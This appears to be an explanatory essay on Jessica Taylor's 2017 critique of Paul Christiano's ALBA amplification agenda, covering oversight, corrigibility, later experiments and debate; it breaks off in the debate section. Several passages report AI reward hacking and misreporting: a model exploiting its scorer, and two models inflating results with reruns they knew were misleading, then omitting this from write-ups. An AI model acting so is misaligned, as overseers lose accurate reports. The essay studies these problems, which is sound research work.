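# Jessica Taylor's 2017 critique of Paul Christiano's amplification agenda

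## What had Christiano proposed, and where did Taylor stand?

On AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, Paul Christiano defined AI alignment as the problem of building AI systems that try to do what their users want. In 2016 Christiano, a computer scientist then finishing a PhD, had published a scheme on Medium for training such systems in stages. People supervise a weak AI system, then use it to help them supervise a slightly stronger one, and so on. He named the scheme ALBA, short for "algorithm learning by bootstrapped approval-maximization".

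ALBA is an early member of a family of schemes now called iterated amplification. These schemes all alternate between two operations. Amplification turns a fast agent into a slower but more capable system by giving it more time, more memory or copies of itself. Distillation trains a new fast agent on rewards or examples from the slow system. A later critique hosted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, treats "ALBA" and "Iterated Distillation and Amplification" as two descriptions of one approach (MIRI 2018).

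Jessica Taylor published her assessment, *Current thoughts on Paul Christano's research agenda* (2017), on 16 July 2017. (The title misspells Christiano's name, and the date comes from GreaterWrong, an alternative front end to the forum LessWrong.) In this short post, Taylor describes her opinions as "strong and weakly held". Christiano replied underneath that he mostly agreed with how she had characterised his position, so the post is a useful guide to where they disagreed. A year later, *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018), which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, still recommended Taylor's writing as good prior discussion.

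### Messy AI and principled AI

Taylor came to the subject from MIRI. MIRI's *July 2015 Newsletter* (2015) mentions her as a new hire, and a year later she was first author of the institute's second research agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016). In it, she and her colleagues surveyed eight research areas and asked what design principles would keep increasingly autonomous learning systems in line with their operators' interests. Taylor notes in her critique that she was not employed at MIRI when she wrote it, and MIRI's *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017) announced her departure nine days after the post, so the post shouldn't be taken as MIRI's official answer to Christiano.

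MIRI and Christiano had disagreed for years about where to put the effort. MIRI's older agenda, which Soares and Fallenstein set out in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, starts from theory. Its topics include decision theory, "logical uncertainty" (uncertainty about facts that follow from what one already knows, such as an unproved theorem) and how an agent can trust a successor smarter than itself. Christiano wanted to start from whatever AI systems people were building.

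In early 2017 Taylor had written a long post on this disagreement, and MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* (2017) pointed readers to it. She asked whether researchers should try to align "messy" AI or build "principled" AI instead. A messy system is found by gradient descent or brute-force search, and it works although nobody designed its reasoning. A principled system implements a theory of reasoning, in the spirit of Bayesian probability theory, that its designers understand.

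Taylor described both camps as starting from the same worries: a very intelligent agent can have silly goals, almost any goal gives an advanced agent reasons to gather resources and deceive its operators, and patching one such failure tends to produce another. Their intuitions then differ. The MIRI side thinks that training a neural network just moves confusion about intelligence inside the network, where nobody can see it. If researchers could work out how good reasoning proceeds, they could build a system that follows those steps and explain why it does what it does. For example, a person can go through the steps of the minimax algorithm for playing games in their head and see why the program chose its move.

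Christiano started from the assumption that nearly all technical problems are either tractable or impossible for a reason one can state. He therefore thought researchers should try for a full solution until they find a clear obstruction. He also thought that, because safety researchers are a small part of the field and unlikely to beat everyone else at making AI more capable, they should look for ways to make aligned versions of whatever methods succeed elsewhere.

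Taylor found all of these intuitions at least somewhat compelling. She remained "somewhat optimistic" about Christiano's strategy and was pessimistic about the alternatives, but she thought it might fail because finding a recipe that turns every unaligned design into an aligned one could be far harder than finding one good AI system. She also thought the two programmes might fit together, with agent-foundations research supplying slow, idealised methods of reasoning and something like ALBA distilling them into fast agents. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who also appears under the July post, commented that he was more pessimistic than either camp. Taylor's view was much friendlier to Christiano than one might expect from a MIRI researcher, which is important context for the July critique.

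### How ALBA works

Christiano (2017) stated his goal most compactly in *Scalable AI control*, a set of slides from January 2017. Given a "benchmark" AI that developers could build without regard for safety, he asks for an "aligned analog" made from the same ingredients. The analog must be aligned and nearly as efficient as the benchmark, and must stay that way as the ingredients improve. He calls a system "competitive" if it is nearly as capable and cheap as its unaligned rivals. Competitiveness matters because, if the aligned version costs much more, developers will skimp on alignment and unaligned AI will gain influence, at which point the problem becomes one for law and politics.

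ALBA is an attempt to build an aligned analog of one benchmark, a model-free reinforcement learner. Such an agent tries actions and gradually favors those that earn more reward, without using an explicit model of the world to plan ahead. What it learns to do therefore depends on where the rewards come from.

1. Start with a human overseer, B0.
2. Train a learner, A1, on B0's approval: the human looks at an action and scores how good it seems. Throttle A1, for instance by limiting the size of its network, so that it stays less capable than the person judging it.
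3. Build B1 by letting the human work with many copies of A1 and take much longer over each decision. B1 is slow and expensive, but it should judge better than the human alone.
4. Use B1 to train the next learner, A2, with a looser throttle. A2 is fast again.
5. Combine the human with copies of A2 to get B2, train A3, and repeat until the throttle is off.

Suppose the task is to find contradictions in contracts. A1 can compare two clauses. B1 is a lawyer working for an afternoon with a hundred copies of A1. Each copy compares a different pair of clauses, and the lawyer combines the findings into a verdict on the whole contract. A2 learns from those verdicts to judge a whole contract in a second. With a hundred copies of A2, the lawyer can check all of a company's contracts.

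The overseer can limit the human time this takes by reviewing only a small sample of decisions, provided the learner cannot tell which ones. If a learner makes one decision a second and a review takes a day, reviewing one decision in a million adds an average of less than a tenth of a second of oversight per decision.

If distillation were perfect, A1 would be as good as the human it learned from, so B1 would be a person consulting copies of that person. A2 would match B1, and B2 would be a person consulting people who consult people. Christiano calls the limit of this process HCH, which stands for "humans consulting HCH". It is an idealised tree of humans in which each one answers a question by passing sub-questions to copies of themselves. If each person passes on ten sub-questions, a tree with three levels below the top already contains 1,111 people. Amplification trains a fast imitation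 of this tree, so it gains nothing if the tree would not reason well.

### The inductive argument

The argument that ALBA preserves alignment is structured as a proof by induction, though Christiano did not have the proof. In it, an agent is "aligned at capacity c" if it works in its user's interests when operating at ability level c. (Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, objected that "aligned" has no clear meaning without reference to a level of capacity.) The argument depends on two claims.

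Under the bootstrapping lemma, amplifying a learner that is aligned at capacity c produces a slow system that is aligned at some higher capacity. Under the oversight lemma, an aligned overseer that is sufficiently more capable than the learner will train it to be aligned too, and about as capable as an unaligned learner of the same size. The argument starts with the human overseer. The first learner, A1, is aligned by the oversight lemma. The slow system built from it, B1, is aligned at a higher capacity by the bootstrapping lemma. The next learner, A2, is aligned by the oversight lemma, and so on.

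There is a condition hidden in "sufficiently". Treat capacity as a single number, which is a simplification, and say that amplification multiplies it by g while safe training requires the overseer to be k times as capable as the learner. Then each round gives

c(n+1) = (g / k) × c(n).

The agents get stronger only if g is greater than k. With g = 3 and k = 2, capacity grows by half each round and nearly 58-fold in ten rounds. With g = 1.5 and k = 2, it shrinks, and ALBA is safe but useless even if both lemmas are true.

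### The weak points Christiano named

Christiano was open about how much was missing. He wrote code for ALBA to force himself to be precise, and ran it with mocked-up AI capabilities. In the notes to that code (*alba*), he calls the system theoretical and says it has "a number of deal-breaking problems". Three of the difficulties he discussed matter most for what follows.

One is that the learner may notice something its overseer misses. Informed oversight is the problem of letting an overseer learn enough about how an agent chose an action to judge that action well. *Informed oversight*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, gives a formal version. An overseer B with a utility function U gives an agent A a reward of B(y) for an action y. Maximising this reward is the same as maximising U if B(y) is an "efficient" estimate of U(y) relative to A, meaning roughly that A cannot predict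 which way B's estimate will err. If A can predict the error, it gets more reward by exploiting it than by doing good work. The problem remains even if B is more intelligent than A. A professor may be cleverer than a student in every respect and still fail to spot a plagiarised essay, because only the student knows where the text came from.

A learner that behaves well in training may also fail on unfamiliar inputs. Statistical learning theory offers good guarantees when the test cases come from the same distribution as the training cases. When the two differ visibly, the training data can't show which models will generalise. Christiano's proposed remedy is a red team, a person or system that searches for inputs on which the trained agent would behave badly, so that the overseer can train on those as well. The red team has to be good enough to find the failures that matter.

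The third is that errors may compound. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent errs on 1 question in 10,000, that the amplified system asks it 100 questions to produce one answer, and that any single error makes that answer wrong. The amplified system then has a 1 − 0.9999^100, or about 1%, chance of failure. If that system is distilled into a new agent with the same 1% error rate and amplified again, the chance of failure rises to 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

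That calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the system has no redundancy to catch mistakes. If we add redundancy by having five independent copies of the first amplified system vote on each answer, the majority is wrong only when at least three copies fail at once. That happens about once in 100,000 questions, a tenth as often as the original agent erred, but the system must ask 500 questions instead of 100.

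However, voting helps only to the extent that the copies fail independently. Copies of one trained network have the same weights and so the same blind spots, and an input that fools one may well fool all five. Systematic errors that every copy makes are therefore harder to deal with than random slips.

Some errors are also harder to recover from than others. A user can recover when an agent misreads a contract, but recovery is harder when the agent has learned to please its overseer by hiding mistakes. This is part of why Christiano emphasizes corrigibility so strongly, by which he means an agent's disposition to help its users and keep them informed and in control. If that disposition survives each round, people can find and fix the other errors later.

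### What Taylor objected to

A reader who has just worked through the numbers might expect Taylor to press this point. She does not. Nowhere in the post does she argue that alignment decays from round to round. Her criticisms concern the scope of the scheme and whether anyone can establish the claims on which it depends. She also gives Christiano considerable credit: ALBA had improved her own understanding of alignment, she expected corrigibility to become an important tool, and she admired his willingness to go "for the throat" and attempt the whole problem. Her objections are these:

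- **Strategy.** Taylor reads the agenda as a plan in which good actors copy the "expansion strategy" of bad ones (how they gain influence) while keeping their own "payload" (what they then use it for). She doubts that the two come apart so cleanly where humans are involved, since power corrupts people, and doubts that most powerful actors would choose a good payload anyway.
- **Scope.** ALBA can match only those rivals whose abilities come from learning. It has no counterpart to a system that gets its power from search, logic or some other form of reasoning that is hard to learn.
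- **Formal analysis.** Nobody yet has the theory needed to analyse amplification, informed oversight or red teams mathematically.
- **Plausibility.** The case for ALBA rests on each component plausibly working, and Taylor thinks that arguments of this type give researchers very little to act on.

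## Does the scheme work only against rivals that rely on learning?

Taylor's complaint about scope follows from how she understood the agenda's purpose. In *Current thoughts on Paul Christiano's research agenda*, she loosely defines AI alignment as getting people and computers, as a single system, to achieve something good. Alignment research is then a kind of strategy, and she suggests drawing on intuitions from history, law, economics and political philosophy.

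### The agenda as a strategy

Taylor attributes nine assumptions to Christiano and calls them a caricature. Four of them are about influence. Agents first maximise their influence and later use it to fulfil their values. Any strategy therefore splits into an expansion strategy and a payload, which can in principle vary independently. An agent's power after the first phase depends on its starting power and how effective its expansion strategy is. The outcome is good if agents with good payloads then hold the vast majority of power.

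The other five are about the actors. Almost all powerful actors start with good values. Choosing a good payload isn't hard, since an actor could leave the moral questions to some form of society that is likely to think them through well. Powerful actors can't coordinate, so each must expand alone. Some have bad values. Good actors can anticipate the bad ones' expansion strategies and copy them while keeping their own payload.

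The strategy follows from these assumptions. Good actors begin with most of the power and will still have most of it at the end if they grow as fast as the bad ones, which is why Christiano insists that aligned AI be competitive. If, for example, good actors start with 95% of all influence and both groups double theirs every year, the good actors' share stays at 95%. If their aligned AI is only nine-tenths as effective, so that their influence grows 1.8-fold a year, their share falls to about 87% after ten years and about 45% after thirty.

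### Taylor's doubts about the strategy

Taylor accepts the split between expansion and payload for highly programmable, fully automated systems. She thinks it is mostly wrong for systems that include people, because power can corrupt people. Christiano did not reply to this point, though it applies directly to ALBA, where every overseer includes a human.

She also thinks that powerful actors can coordinate, and that altruists should be better at it than others because altruism partly derives from coordination. Christiano answered that he doesn't assume otherwise. He worries about a weak actor who stands to gain from unrestrained competition and would refuse to join a coalition without extremely generous terms. The strong actors could change that only by force, which he thought they might well use. He described alignment as a first line of defense or a complement to regulation. He agreed that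 good coordination can make up for technical weakness, but disagreed that concern for future generations comes from coordination. He thought it was more like an evolutionary by-product.

Taylor also questions treating power as a single quantity. People with knowledge can be influential without resources, and gaining resources may make someone's beliefs worse, since others then have more reason to deceive them. Christiano replied that he means something like total influence, the output of all competition and bargaining, so being "competitive" covers science, persuasion and war as well as wealth. This answers the objection that he left out knowledge, but it makes competitiveness very hard to measure, because an aligned system would have to keep up in all of those contests.

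The most damaging doubt, if it is right, is Taylor's view that most powerful interests today would probably not select a good payload, mostly because they don't think well about such abstract questions. Perhaps nobody currently would. In that case, a method that lets everyone keep their share of influence preserves a bad distribution. Good actors would need what she calls asymmetric strategies, which help them more than they help others.

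Christiano did not dispute this directly, but further down the thread he told Wei Dai that an aligned AI only has to be competent and help people stay in control while they reflect in whatever way they prefer. This makes a good payload easier to choose, since an actor can put off the hard moral questions, but it doesn't help with an actor who has no interest in reflecting.

### Abilities that feedback does not explain

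Even if every powerful actor were good, copying would fail against a rival whose expansion strategy they could not copy. Taylor argues that ALBA has this weakness. An ALBA agent learns from rewards, so it can match the part of a rival's ability that comes from learning. She describes this kind of learning as modelling the world as a set of nested feedback loops.

On this view, learning can account for object recognition, because a system can guess that a picture shows a dog, find out whether it was right, and adjust. It can't account for philosophy, because philosophers get no comparable feedback on whether an argument has succeeded. A person could grade philosophical arguments and train a system on the grades, but that wouldn't explain how the person became able to judge arguments. Taylor compares learning to the work of an investor, who looks for signs that a project will succeed, whereas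 an entrepreneur has to reason about the project itself in order to run it.

She then lists three ways in which people could have good grounds to expect an AI system to be powerful without having explained its power as learning:

- Its designers might organise it very much like a human brain. They could expect it to behave like one without knowing how much of the brain's intelligence is learning.
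- Natural selection might produce it in a single large world. If the designers could split that world into many small ones, they might treat each as a hypothesis and keep the best, which is close to ordinary learning. In one undivided world the creatures compete with each other, and there is no separate reward signal for an overseer to take over.
- People might come to understand reasoning well enough to build a system that follows their theory of it. This is the "principled" AI that MIRI's researchers hoped for.

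If any of these works and learning does not keep up, ALBA has no equivalent. The argument shows that the scheme is incomplete. Whether the gap matters in practice depends on how AI gets its abilities, which was an open empirical question in 2017.

### Christiano's replies

Christiano agreed that AI has many drivers other than learning, and gave three reasons for starting with it. Learning was already the dominant component of powerful AI, which made it more urgent and easier to study. It also posed much harder safety problems than the other techniques under discussion. Finally, it seemed to be the hard part of analysing the alternatives, because he got stuck on learning when he tried to analyse evolution, the fine-tuning of brain-inspired designs, or reasoning.

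The last reason is the strongest response to Taylor's list. If learning is the least understood part of each of her three routes to powerful AI, then a solution for learning is progress on all of them. Taylor recalled a related idea from her conversations with Christiano, that one might analyze evolution as a combination of selection and deliberation and use that analysis to build an aligned version. Neither of them had such an analysis. Wei Dai questioned the claim about safety, asking why learning should be so much harder to make safe. Christiano answered several of his other questions but not that one.

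Wei Dai also asked what a realistic design would look like if ALBA had no search or logic in it. Christiano replied that one can build an AI from learning alone, by evolution or model-free reinforcement learning. He thought this was the most likely possibility, though not a particularly likely one. Otherwise, a design would combine aligned learning with whatever else proved useful, and he hoped for "safe and safely composable versions of each important AI ingredient".

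Christiano claimed that adding search and planning to ALBA would be straightforward. The main obstacle was security amplification, or making the amplified system harder to fool than the agents inside it, and ALBA had to solve that anyway. He was vaguer about logic because he couldn't say what a useful technique would look like beyond running the agent for a while. Wei Dai said the extension was obvious to Christiano but perhaps not to anyone else, and asked for a post about it.

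### Learned reasoning since 2017

Three months later, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero provided an example of search inside a learning system. It learned to play Go without training on human games. Its neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. A tree search uses those outputs to explore many continuations and produces better move probabilities. Training then adjusts the network to predict the search's probabilities and the winner of the game.

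In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017), Christiano pointed out that AlphaGo Zero resembles his own scheme. The network is the fast agent, the search amplifies it, and training distills the result. If powerful AI happened to look like this, he wrote, a solution to amplification might get researchers "much of the way" to an aligned AI. Search can therefore be part of the scheme, as the amplification step, and a network can learn much of what it finds. But a tree search that pursues a simple goal in the real world would not preserve alignment, and a commenter under the post thought that making distillation safe was the harder problem. Go also has a winner, so it is well within the range of problems that Taylor had already accepted learning could handle.

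Her contrast between learning and reasoning held up less well once language models learned to reason. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, started from a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained on web pages and e-books. They gave it problems in mathematics, coding and logic and let it write out its thinking before each answer. They rewarded it for correct final answers and for output in the right format. They left out human examples of how to reason because they suspected such examples would limit what the model could discover.

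For each question the model produced 16 answers, and training compared each answer with the rest of its group:

advantage of an answer = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation.

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct and each correct answer earns one point, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. A correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and a wrong one about −0.6, so training makes the thinking that led to correct answers more likely. After 10,400 training steps, the model's score on the 2024 AIME, a hard American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Choosing the most common of many answers to each problem gave a score of 86.7%. The model's responses also grew much longer, and it began to check its work and try alternative approaches, although nobody had taught it to.

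This is reasoning in any ordinary sense, and it came from feedback on answers. Feedback didn't produce the ability from nothing, because the base model had already been trained on a great deal of human reasoning, but that was training too. It seems that Taylor was wrong to set learning against reasoning, and that Christiano was right to expect learning to dominate.

By 2026 such systems were solving famous open problems. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that OpenAI formulated its results fully in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step of a proof. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams,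 2026) reports that he published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean rather than as a traditional paper.

The AI did more of the reasoning in some of these cases than in others. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Alpöge spent months guiding Claude with expert knowledge, while most of the 377 results that OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt. The single-prompt results are better evidence of what a learned system can do without a human strategist.

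None of this settles Taylor's philosophy example. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be very hard to find, but a program could check it once it was written in Lean, and philosophy has no counterpart to Lean. Taylor herself had put mathematics among the "easy" domains, by which she meant that search procedures exist for proving or disproving a claim. At most, these successes could show that skills a model learns on checkable problems carry over to uncheckable ones, and testing that requires looking at other kinds of work.

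### Work that is hard to check

Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek ran into this limit on tasks such as writing, where no rule can tell a good result from a bad one. They used a second model to score the output and found that, with longer training, the main model learned to exploit the scorer. They used those scores only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final round of training. They called extending their method to such tasks an open challenge.

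AI research makes a good test because it mixes the two kinds of work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an AI agent with six days, $3,000 of credit for calling AI models, and further credit for experiments. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the original papers' authors graded the agents' papers and rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

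Part of what went wrong fits Taylor's account. No automatic score told the agents when they had answered a question adequately, and they judged this poorly themselves. They tested their hypotheses on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. But they did have some feedback. They sent their drafts for AI review dozens of times, never got an acceptance, and received many of the criticisms that the human graders later made. They mostly responded by adding caveats. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the credit unspent, which a lack of feedback can't explain by itself.

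This is early evidence, because there were only two papers and the graders knew an AI had written them. A repeat on one of the questions, with a different model and different software, failed in much the same ways.

Owen and Bye (2026) ran a narrower test at the research group Epoch AI, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* They asked two models to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent human paper that the models had not seen, and gave each 3,000 hours of GPU time. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain after adjustment for its slower training, and Claude Fable 5 achieved no real gain. The result only weakly supports Taylor's claim about feedback, because the agents could measure how well each technique did. Two newer models that had probably read the paper in training also fell short of its result, which suggests that implementing an idea was difficult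 as well as inventing one.

Learned systems also appear to be improving at work that people have to judge. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded AI on tasks from their own jobs, such as graphic design and planning research projects, by the standards they apply to human work. The best models scored 65% on average. AI had failed every task in a colleague's earlier, smaller attempt.

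More important for the strategic question, an AI system may not need to be good at everything to gain influence quickly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's central estimate that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads the same report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic" acceleration. This is compatible with the failures above, because researchers can supply the judgment and leave the engineering to AI. A rival that relies on learning is already formidable when it works with people who have good judgment.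 If Taylor's gap appears, it will probably be in the tasks those people still do.

### Matching a rival's abilities and aligning them

All of this is about what makes AI capable, and it doesn't show that ALBA could produce an aligned version of the same systems. In DeepSeek's first experiment, the reward came from an answer key, and the researchers did not constrain the reasoning that led to the answer. ALBA's overseer would have to reward good answers about as reliably as an answer key allows, and also notice if the reasoning behind them was turning into something it should not approve of.

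Making that thinking easier for people to follow lowered performance somewhat. When Guo and colleagues first trained the model on a few thousand examples of human-like thinking, its AIME score dropped from 77.9% to 59.0%, which they blamed on the small dataset. Further training brought the final model up to 79.8%. A reward for sticking to one language while thinking also lowered performance slightly. These losses are small and mostly recoverable, which is encouraging for anyone who wants aligned systems to be competitive, but an overseer needs more than readable reasoning.

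Formal proof is the most favorable case, because the checker judges correctness almost perfectly. The volunteers who certified the Riemann proof used several checkers, two of which came with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof (Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Such precautions had only recently become necessary. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recounts that AI models had become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers, and that people worried an agent might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem, though Breitner had not seen an agent try this without being asked to. In this case, at least, a useful logical component might look like a proof checker, a small program that people understand and that judges the output of a large program too opaque for them to understand.

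Checking a proof establishes only that the theorem is true. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports an independent check of all 175,187 files that found no errors, while a 265-page draft explanation of the proof still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove outright. An overseer can therefore be certain that a result is true without understanding how the agent reached it, and a correct theorem is no evidence of what the agent would do on a task with a weaker judge.

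In the Epoch experiment, both models reran nearly identical training runs so that random variation would make their methods look better. Owen and Bye found in the transcripts that both had recognised this would falsely inflate their scores. One model's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and the other's left them out, so the researchers had to check every result themselves. This supports Christiano's view that learning poses a hard safety problem. It is still unknown whether this problem is harder than those of a brain-like, evolved or theory-based system, because none of those routes has produced a system of comparable ability.

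## Can the claim that alignment is preserved be proved or tested?

Learned systems already exploit what their overseers fail to check, so anyone relying on ALBA needs a reason to expect its overseers to do better. Christiano meant his argument by induction to provide one, but Taylor doubted that anyone could establish its two lemmas with the theory available in 2017.

### Why a proof was out of reach

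Taylor's first objection in *Current thoughts on Paul Christiano's research agenda* is that analysing amplification requires a model of humans as "computationally bounded" agents, which can do only a limited amount of thinking. Standard theories of rationality instead describe an ideal reasoner, which already knows everything that follows from its beliefs and so gains nothing by passing sub-questions to copies of itself. HCH, the tree of people consulting people, is useful only for reasoners who can't answer a hard question directly but can split it up and use the answers to the parts. Taylor knew of no model of agents under which HCH would work. Even if someone found one, she thought it would be quite hard to show that humans fit it.

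The same difficulty affects informed oversight, because whether a learner can predict its overseer's errors depends on how much computation each can do. Analysing a red team also requires comparing its capabilities with the learner's. Taylor adds that a formal account of "power" would need decision theory and logical uncertainty, both of which MIRI studies.

She traces much of this to a mismatch. Amplification makes sense for agents that deliberate, as people do when they think something through over time, but ALBA aligns agents that learn from feedback. A theory of learning therefore doesn't explain why the human part of the system reasons well.

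Her second objection is to plausibility arguments. Someone who finds a claim plausible usually has no detailed model in which it is probably true, and a proof would require such a model.

*Paul’s research agenda FAQ* contains a good example of this kind of argument, in support of the idea that people of ordinary ability could reach any difficult insight given enough time. Suppose a person with an IQ of 180 could prove Fermat's Last Theorem in 2,000 years, starting from arithmetic. Suppose also that someone 20 points lower needs 100 years to make one year of that person's progress, and that the same holds for each further 20 points. A person with an IQ of 120 is three steps down and would need

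2,000 × 100 × 100 × 100 = 2 billion years.

In theory, HCH can supply that much thinking. Each premise sounds reasonable, but nobody knows how to measure the factor of 100. The conclusion is false if there is a level of ability below which progress stops. Christiano thinks there is such a threshold, with chimpanzees below it and most humans above.

### Evidence in place of proof

Christiano was more optimistic about theory. He thought researchers could analyse all three components with a realistic amount of philosophical progress, perhaps using only abstractions such as "optimization power", and without any model of bounded rationality. For amplification, he was aiming for "plausible empirical assumptions plus very good evidence for those assumptions", and did not expect a formal argument. He also expected "many more pivots and adjustments", but did not expect the arguments to stay as weak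 as they were then.

This is a reasonable standard, and most engineering meets no higher one, but the evidence has to come from systems weaker than the ones people are worried about. Stuart Armstrong's objection to the phrase "aligned at capacity c" shows why this matters. A reward might match human happiness in ordinary circumstances, and each agent in a chain might pass it on faithfully. Eventually one agent could be powerful enough to push the world into circumstances that nobody considered, where maximising the same reward is disastrous. Every test of the weaker agents would have gone well, because the reward never changed.

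Christiano granted that his abstractions were a likely place for the whole approach to break down. He suggested replacing "aligned at capacity c" with "trying its best to do what we want". An agent is not trying its best if it pursues an outcome that it can see people would object to. The new definition deals with Armstrong's example if the agent keeps trying in unfamiliar situations. Christiano treated ensuring this as a separate problem about making machine learning reliable. But the new definition makes it harder to test whether alignment is preserved, because an experimenter has to find out what an agent is trying to do as well as what it does.

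In the 2018 critique that MIRI hosted, MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky complained that he could find no single, concrete setting of the scheme's variables at which all of it worked. One variable is how accurately the AI imitates people. An AI that imitates good people exactly will share their good character, but an AI capable of exact imitation is already dangerously powerful. A weaker AI can manage a looser imitation, but this may not preserve their character. Another variable is how long each simulated person can think. A civilisation of long-lived researchers could probably solve hard problems, but people can supply enough training data only if each simulated person works for about a day.

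Yudkowsky also argued that a system built from aligned parts may not itself be aligned. The people in a large bureaucracy can't steer it with their good intentions if none of them understands what it is doing. Christiano agreed that this could happen, and said he was not relying on perfect imitation. His plan was to build weak agents that do no harmful optimisation and combine them without introducing any. He thought they disagreed mainly about whether cognitive work can be decomposed, and he wanted to settle that by experiment.

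The FAQ, published a few months later, lists what he considered the most important open problems:

- **Worst-case guarantees.** How can anyone be sure that training has not produced an agent that subverts its overseer?
- **Transparent cognition.** How can people extract the concepts and facts that a trained system uses?
- **Formalizing corrigibility.** Can anyone define the disposition precisely enough to prove that training will produce and keep it?
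- **Aligned amplification.** Can people decompose every task they care about without introducing new failures?

It concedes much of Taylor's first objection. It describes the agenda as "not very close" to completion, and says that formalising corrigibility might require formalising parts of good reasoning, and so might need substantial progress on MIRI-style research.

### A test on problems with known answers

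The promised experiments began with puzzles. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, trained a neural network on five algorithmic tasks without showing it the correct answers to the full problems. One task uses a permutation σ, a rule that sends each of up to 64 items to another item. The network has to say where item x ends up after 32 applications of the rule. A decomposer splits the question in two:

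σ³²(x) = σ¹⁶(σ¹⁶(x)).

The decomposer queries the network for where x goes after 16 applications, then for where that item goes after 16 more. It splits each of those questions again, down to a single application, which it can look up. The network's answers are random at first. As it learns the simplest answers, the decomposer combines them into answers to slightly harder questions, and the network trains on those answers.

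The network learned all five tasks almost as quickly as one trained on the true answers, using about twice as much computation per question. The decomposer answered between 6,000 and 24,000 queries per task, while ordinary training used tens of millions of examples. Combining several answers slightly reduced accuracy at each level, but not enough to stop the process. This is evidence that amplification and distillation can work together when the learner keeps changing and there is no outside reward.

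However, the decomposer was a program that the researchers had written by hand, so the experiment did not include the person whom nobody could model. Christiano and colleagues state that their results provide no evidence about whether humans can decompose interesting tasks in the real world.

They also point out that the trained network discards the decomposition and may solve a problem completely differently. This makes the method more powerful, since splitting a problem into independent pieces is often inefficient. But it is a drawback for alignment, because approving every step in the decomposition does not amount to approving what the network learned to do. The puzzles couldn't reveal any harm from this because they only measured whether the answers were right.

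### Summarising novels with human overseers

A team at OpenAI that Christiano co-managed then used human feedback again, training versions of GPT-3 to summarise whole novels (Wu, Ouyang et al., 2021, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*). The model could read only 2,048 tokens (word fragments) at once, while the training books averaged more than 100,000 words. A fixed procedure cut each book into passages. The model summarised each passage, then groups of those summaries, and so on until it had summarised the book. People wrote sample summaries and chose between pairs of the model's attempts, and the team trained the model on both. People could judge each step without reading the whole book, so each piece of data cost less than a fiftieth of what it would have otherwise.

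For the final test, the team used the 40 most popular books of 2020, which the model had not seen. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries and rated the other summaries on a scale from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and over 15% scored 5. These scores overlapped with those of human summaries, but the model's summaries were much worse on average.

Whole-book summaries scored lower than the summaries at any individual step, because mistakes low in the tree carried through to the top. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand. The chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model had only the passage and summarized it as a marriage proposal. At higher levels, the human judges compared a summary only with the summaries below it, so they could do this perfectly and still approve a false summary. Someone who suspected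 a mistake could trace it back through the tree to the original text, which is an advantage over an unexplained summary, but this doesn't help with mistakes that nobody suspects.

Decomposition may lose some information entirely. A detail that looks trivial in chapter 2 of a mystery may turn out in chapter 30 to identify the murderer. A slow build-up of resentment may consist of moments that are each too small to mention. Wu and colleagues left open which kinds of tasks people can usefully decompose.

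Training at the higher levels of the tree was also difficult. A model trained only on the first small branch of each tree did about as well as one trained on the whole tree, and the last model trained on full trees was noticeably worse than its predecessor. The team did not distill the process into a single model that maps a book to a summary, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether good behaviour survives repeated rounds of amplification and distillation. It did show that people can supervise a task too large for them to check directly. But it was a very mild test of alignment, since the model had nothing to gain by misreporting what happened in a book.

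### Arguments with a hidden flaw

Debate is closely related to amplification but is designed with more attention to deception. Two AI systems argue for different answers and a human picks the winner. An argument may branch into an enormous tree of claims, but the debaters follow one path down it to a claim small enough for the human to judge. The human doesn't need to see the rest of the tree if the honest debater can always steer toward a flaw in the other side's case.

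Some theorems supported this. In the original debate proposal, a judge with modest computing power could settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Letting debaters question saved copies of each other extended the result to NEXP, which includes problems whose shortest proofs are exponentially long. But both results assumed that the debaters had unlimited computing power.

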